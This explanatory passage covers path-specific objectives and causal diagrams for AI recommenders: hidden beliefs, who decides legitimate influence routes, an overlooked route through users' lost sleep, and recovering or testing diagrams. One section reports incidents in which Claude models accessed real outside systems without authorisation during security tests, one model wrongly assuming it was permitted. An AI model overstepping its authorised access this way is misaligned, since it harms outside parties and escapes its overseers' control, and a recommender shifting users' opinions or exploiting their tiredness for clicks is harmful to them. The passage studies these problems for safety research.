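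For a path-specific objective, the unknown scale does little harm, since holding a variable at its default has the same effect on any scale. The unknown order matters more, because the designer has to work out which learned variable is opinion before she can exclude it. Some methods recover only blocks of variables, so knowledge and opinion may end up in the same block.

### Observing beliefs

A designer can see only signs of a user's opinion, such as her survey answers. Suppose posts add 0.3 clicks by changing users' opinions, but the survey covers only which party they support. If changes of party account for 0.1 of those clicks, holding the survey answers at their default removes only that 0.1. The other 0.2 might come from making users angrier with a party they already opposed. A click predictor that doesn't include anger will count those clicks as a direct effect of the posts, and the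 recommender will still be rewarded for them.

Farquhar and colleagues show that their method can in principle handle hidden states. The designer splits the delicate state into an observed part and an unobserved part, then cuts the paths through both. The agent can't compute the resulting reward, but the designer can if she knows the unobserved part. It is plausible that she knows the memory of a computer she controls, but much less plausible that she knows a person's beliefs.

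### Deciding which routes are legitimate

People can agree on every arrow in a diagram and still disagree about which ones to cut. An app that helps smokers quit might inform them about the risks, frighten them or tell their friends when they relapse. Researchers could learn from data how well each route works, but not whether the app should use it.

The company that builds the system is the obvious candidate to decide which causal paths the agent may use, since it understands the system best. But it also earns money from every path it allows.

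Users have a strong claim to decide which routes through their own minds are allowed. Their choices could settle cases that are mathematically indistinguishable, like the two described earlier. Diana could ask to be nudged to exercise, and Bob could ask not to be shown conspiracy theories. They would have to choose before the system could influence the choice, and they might later regret it.

But a user's consent doesn't cover effects on other people. If a recommender shifts the views of millions of voters, the election result also affects people who have never used the recommender. This is an argument for deciding by law whether some routes are allowed, as many countries already do for trades meant to move a share price. However, a government has its own interest in which political influence counts as legitimate.

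Dividing the decision seems more defensible than giving it to any one party. Users could choose among routes that mainly affect themselves, and the law could set limits on routes that affect others. Companies would also have to publish their diagrams, because outsiders can't object to a permitted route they don't know about.

### A route that nobody drew

Suppose a recommender shows a user 14 posts a day, of three kinds. Some match her interests, and others gain clicks only by changing her opinion. The rest are cliffhangers that keep her up late, and she clicks more when she is tired. The designer has thought of the effect on her opinion but has overlooked the effect on her sleep.

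Suppose also that each kind of post brings diminishing returns, as in the table. The recommender then gets the most clicks by showing the three kinds in the ratio 1 : 9 : 4, the squares of the numbers in front of the square roots. If the designer excludes the route through opinion, the recommender divides the 14 posts between the other two kinds in the ratio 1 : 4.

| Kind of post | Clicks from $n$ posts | Posts a day under ordinary reward | Posts a day with the opinion route excluded |
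|---|---|---|---|
| Matches her interests | $\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | 2.8 |
| Changes her opinion | $3\sqrt{n}$ | 9 | 0 |
| Keeps her awake | $2\sqrt{n}$ | 4 | 11.2 |

The constraint works as intended on opinion, but it nearly triples the number of posts that keep the user awake. The theorem that a missing path means a missing incentive doesn't help, because the path through lost sleep is missing only from the designer's diagram. Her diagram includes the effect of lost sleep in the arrow from posts to clicks, which she permits.

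This assumes that the reward comes from a click predictor fitted to real users. If she instead calculated it in a simulator where users never get tired, the recommender would get no reward for keeping them awake. Omitting a variable from the diagram is therefore most dangerous when it still affects the data.

### Tests with an unexpected connection

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The tests did not involve path-specific objectives, but their design assumed a causal diagram with no arrow from the model's actions to anyone else's computer. A designer who trusted that diagram would have seen no need to guard against effects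 on outside systems.

The error was also hard to trace afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, then searched about 481 million and found no others as severe.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed everything was simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

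Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to proceed. It made this assumption much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to proceed. In terms of the diagram, Opus 4.7 knew the arrow existed but was wrong about whether it was allowed to use it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But the experiments with Mythos 5 suggest giving an agent a more accurate picture of its situation may not be enough to make it stop.

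### Could a capable agent supply the model?

Richens and Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their proof also shows how to recover the model from the agent's decisions.

For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet. We turn on the sprinkler, but tell the agent that with probability $q$ somebody will dry the lawn before the bet is settled. If the sprinkler wets the lawn with probability $p$, the lawn ends up wet with probability $(1-q)p$, and the best bet is "wet" as long as this is above 0.5. We raise $q$ until the agent changes its bet. If that happens at $q = 0.375$, then

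$$(1 - 0.375)\,p = 0.5, \quad \text{so } p = 0.8$$

Doing the same with the sprinkler off gives the probability for that case. If the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler affects the lawn, and we can draw an arrow from the sprinkler to the lawn.

Richens and Everitt show that this works for almost all environments if the agent decides optimally under every mixture of such changes. If it is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak arrows may be missed. The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions, so it excludes a recommender that changes its users. They expect the result can be extended.

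Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that affect their environment. They consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, with a success rate at most a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible. By offering it choices between two goals and seeing which it pursues, one can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

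$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and an optimal agent, this is 0.1 if $n$ is 51 and 0.05 if $n$ is 201. In an artificial environment with 20 states, a simpler version of the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

They also prove that this method can't recover anything from an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action. It may therefore be of little use for agents trained to look one step ahead, as in MONA. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't.

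Neither theorem gives the designer a diagram in human terms. To use the 2024 method, she must specify changes to particular variables, so she can ask about a user's opinion only if she can already define it and say what changing it would mean. The 2025 method also starts from a list of states, and it leaves some arrows undetermined. If a user's knowledge and opinion change in the same step, the recovered probabilities are usually compatible with an arrow in either direction.

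Looking inside the agent may not help either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that the features researchers find in a neural network can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable.

### Testing a diagram

Kenton and colleagues propose checking a diagram by changing how the world responds to an agent and seeing whether the agent adapts. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. By going right, it finds the cheese with probability

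$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. It also changes direction if the ice usually makes it slip the wrong way. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice. The test shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

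They apply the same reasoning to the recommender described earlier that earns predicted clicks. Its diagram has no route from posts through changed opinions to the reward, so Everitt and colleagues had concluded that the recommender was safe. Suppose that posts changed people's opinions differently. If the company had trained its click predictor on past users, those users would have clicked differently, so the predictor would be different and the recommender would learn a different policy. This means the recommender is adapting to how posts change people. If the company had built the predictor in a way that didn't depend on such changes, the policy would stay the same. The original diagram fits both systems, but only the second is safe.

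The test is hard to carry out on a real recommender. Like the earlier behavioural test for intention, it can require the designer to retrain the agent after each change, and she can alter how people form opinions only in a simulation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) calls the method theoretical rather than practical. It also objects that the method treats some variables as "mechanisms" without defining the term, so the same system can count as containing an agent when the diagram includes mechanism variables but not when it omits them.

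The test also wouldn't have revealed that some posts kept the user awake. A designer who doesn't know about sleep can't vary its effects separately. She would find only that posts affect clicks, which her diagram already shows.

### Revising a diagram after a surprise

Unexpected results can reveal a missing variable. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. He expected people to hunt the snakes, but they also bred them to collect the bounty, and many of the snakes escaped. In the paper's model, the snake population is 1 without a bounty. The governor expects the bounty to reduce it to 0, but it rises to 2.

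The governor had given this result a probability of zero, so the usual rule for updating probabilities can't determine what he should believe next. Halpern and colleagues solve this by adding a fallback belief for every result a person considers impossible. The governor's fallback is a model that includes breeding, so he withdraws the bounty. He need not have thought of this model beforehand, but whoever sets up the analysis has to supply it. The method therefore represents how someone revises a diagram but doesn't find the missing variable.

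Some mistakes never lead to a surprise. In another of their examples, a tribe prays before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never learn they are wrong. The designer who overlooked sleep could be in the same position. She expects clicks to rise as the recommender gets better at matching posts to interests, and they do rise, but partly because users are tired. To find out, she would have to run a test that could prove her wrong, such as withholding cliffhangers from some users in the evening and comparing their clicks the next day with other users' clicks.

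Halpern and colleagues also consider a person who suspects that she is missing something but doesn't know what. If an action has probability $\xi$ of producing a surprise, $v^*$ is the value she places on being surprised, and $V$ is the action's value otherwise, she values it at

$$\xi v^* + (1-\xi)V$$

The decision-maker is drawn to a possible surprise only when the actions she already understands bring low rewards. By this reasoning, a company whose recommender is earning well has little reason to look for what its diagram leaves out.
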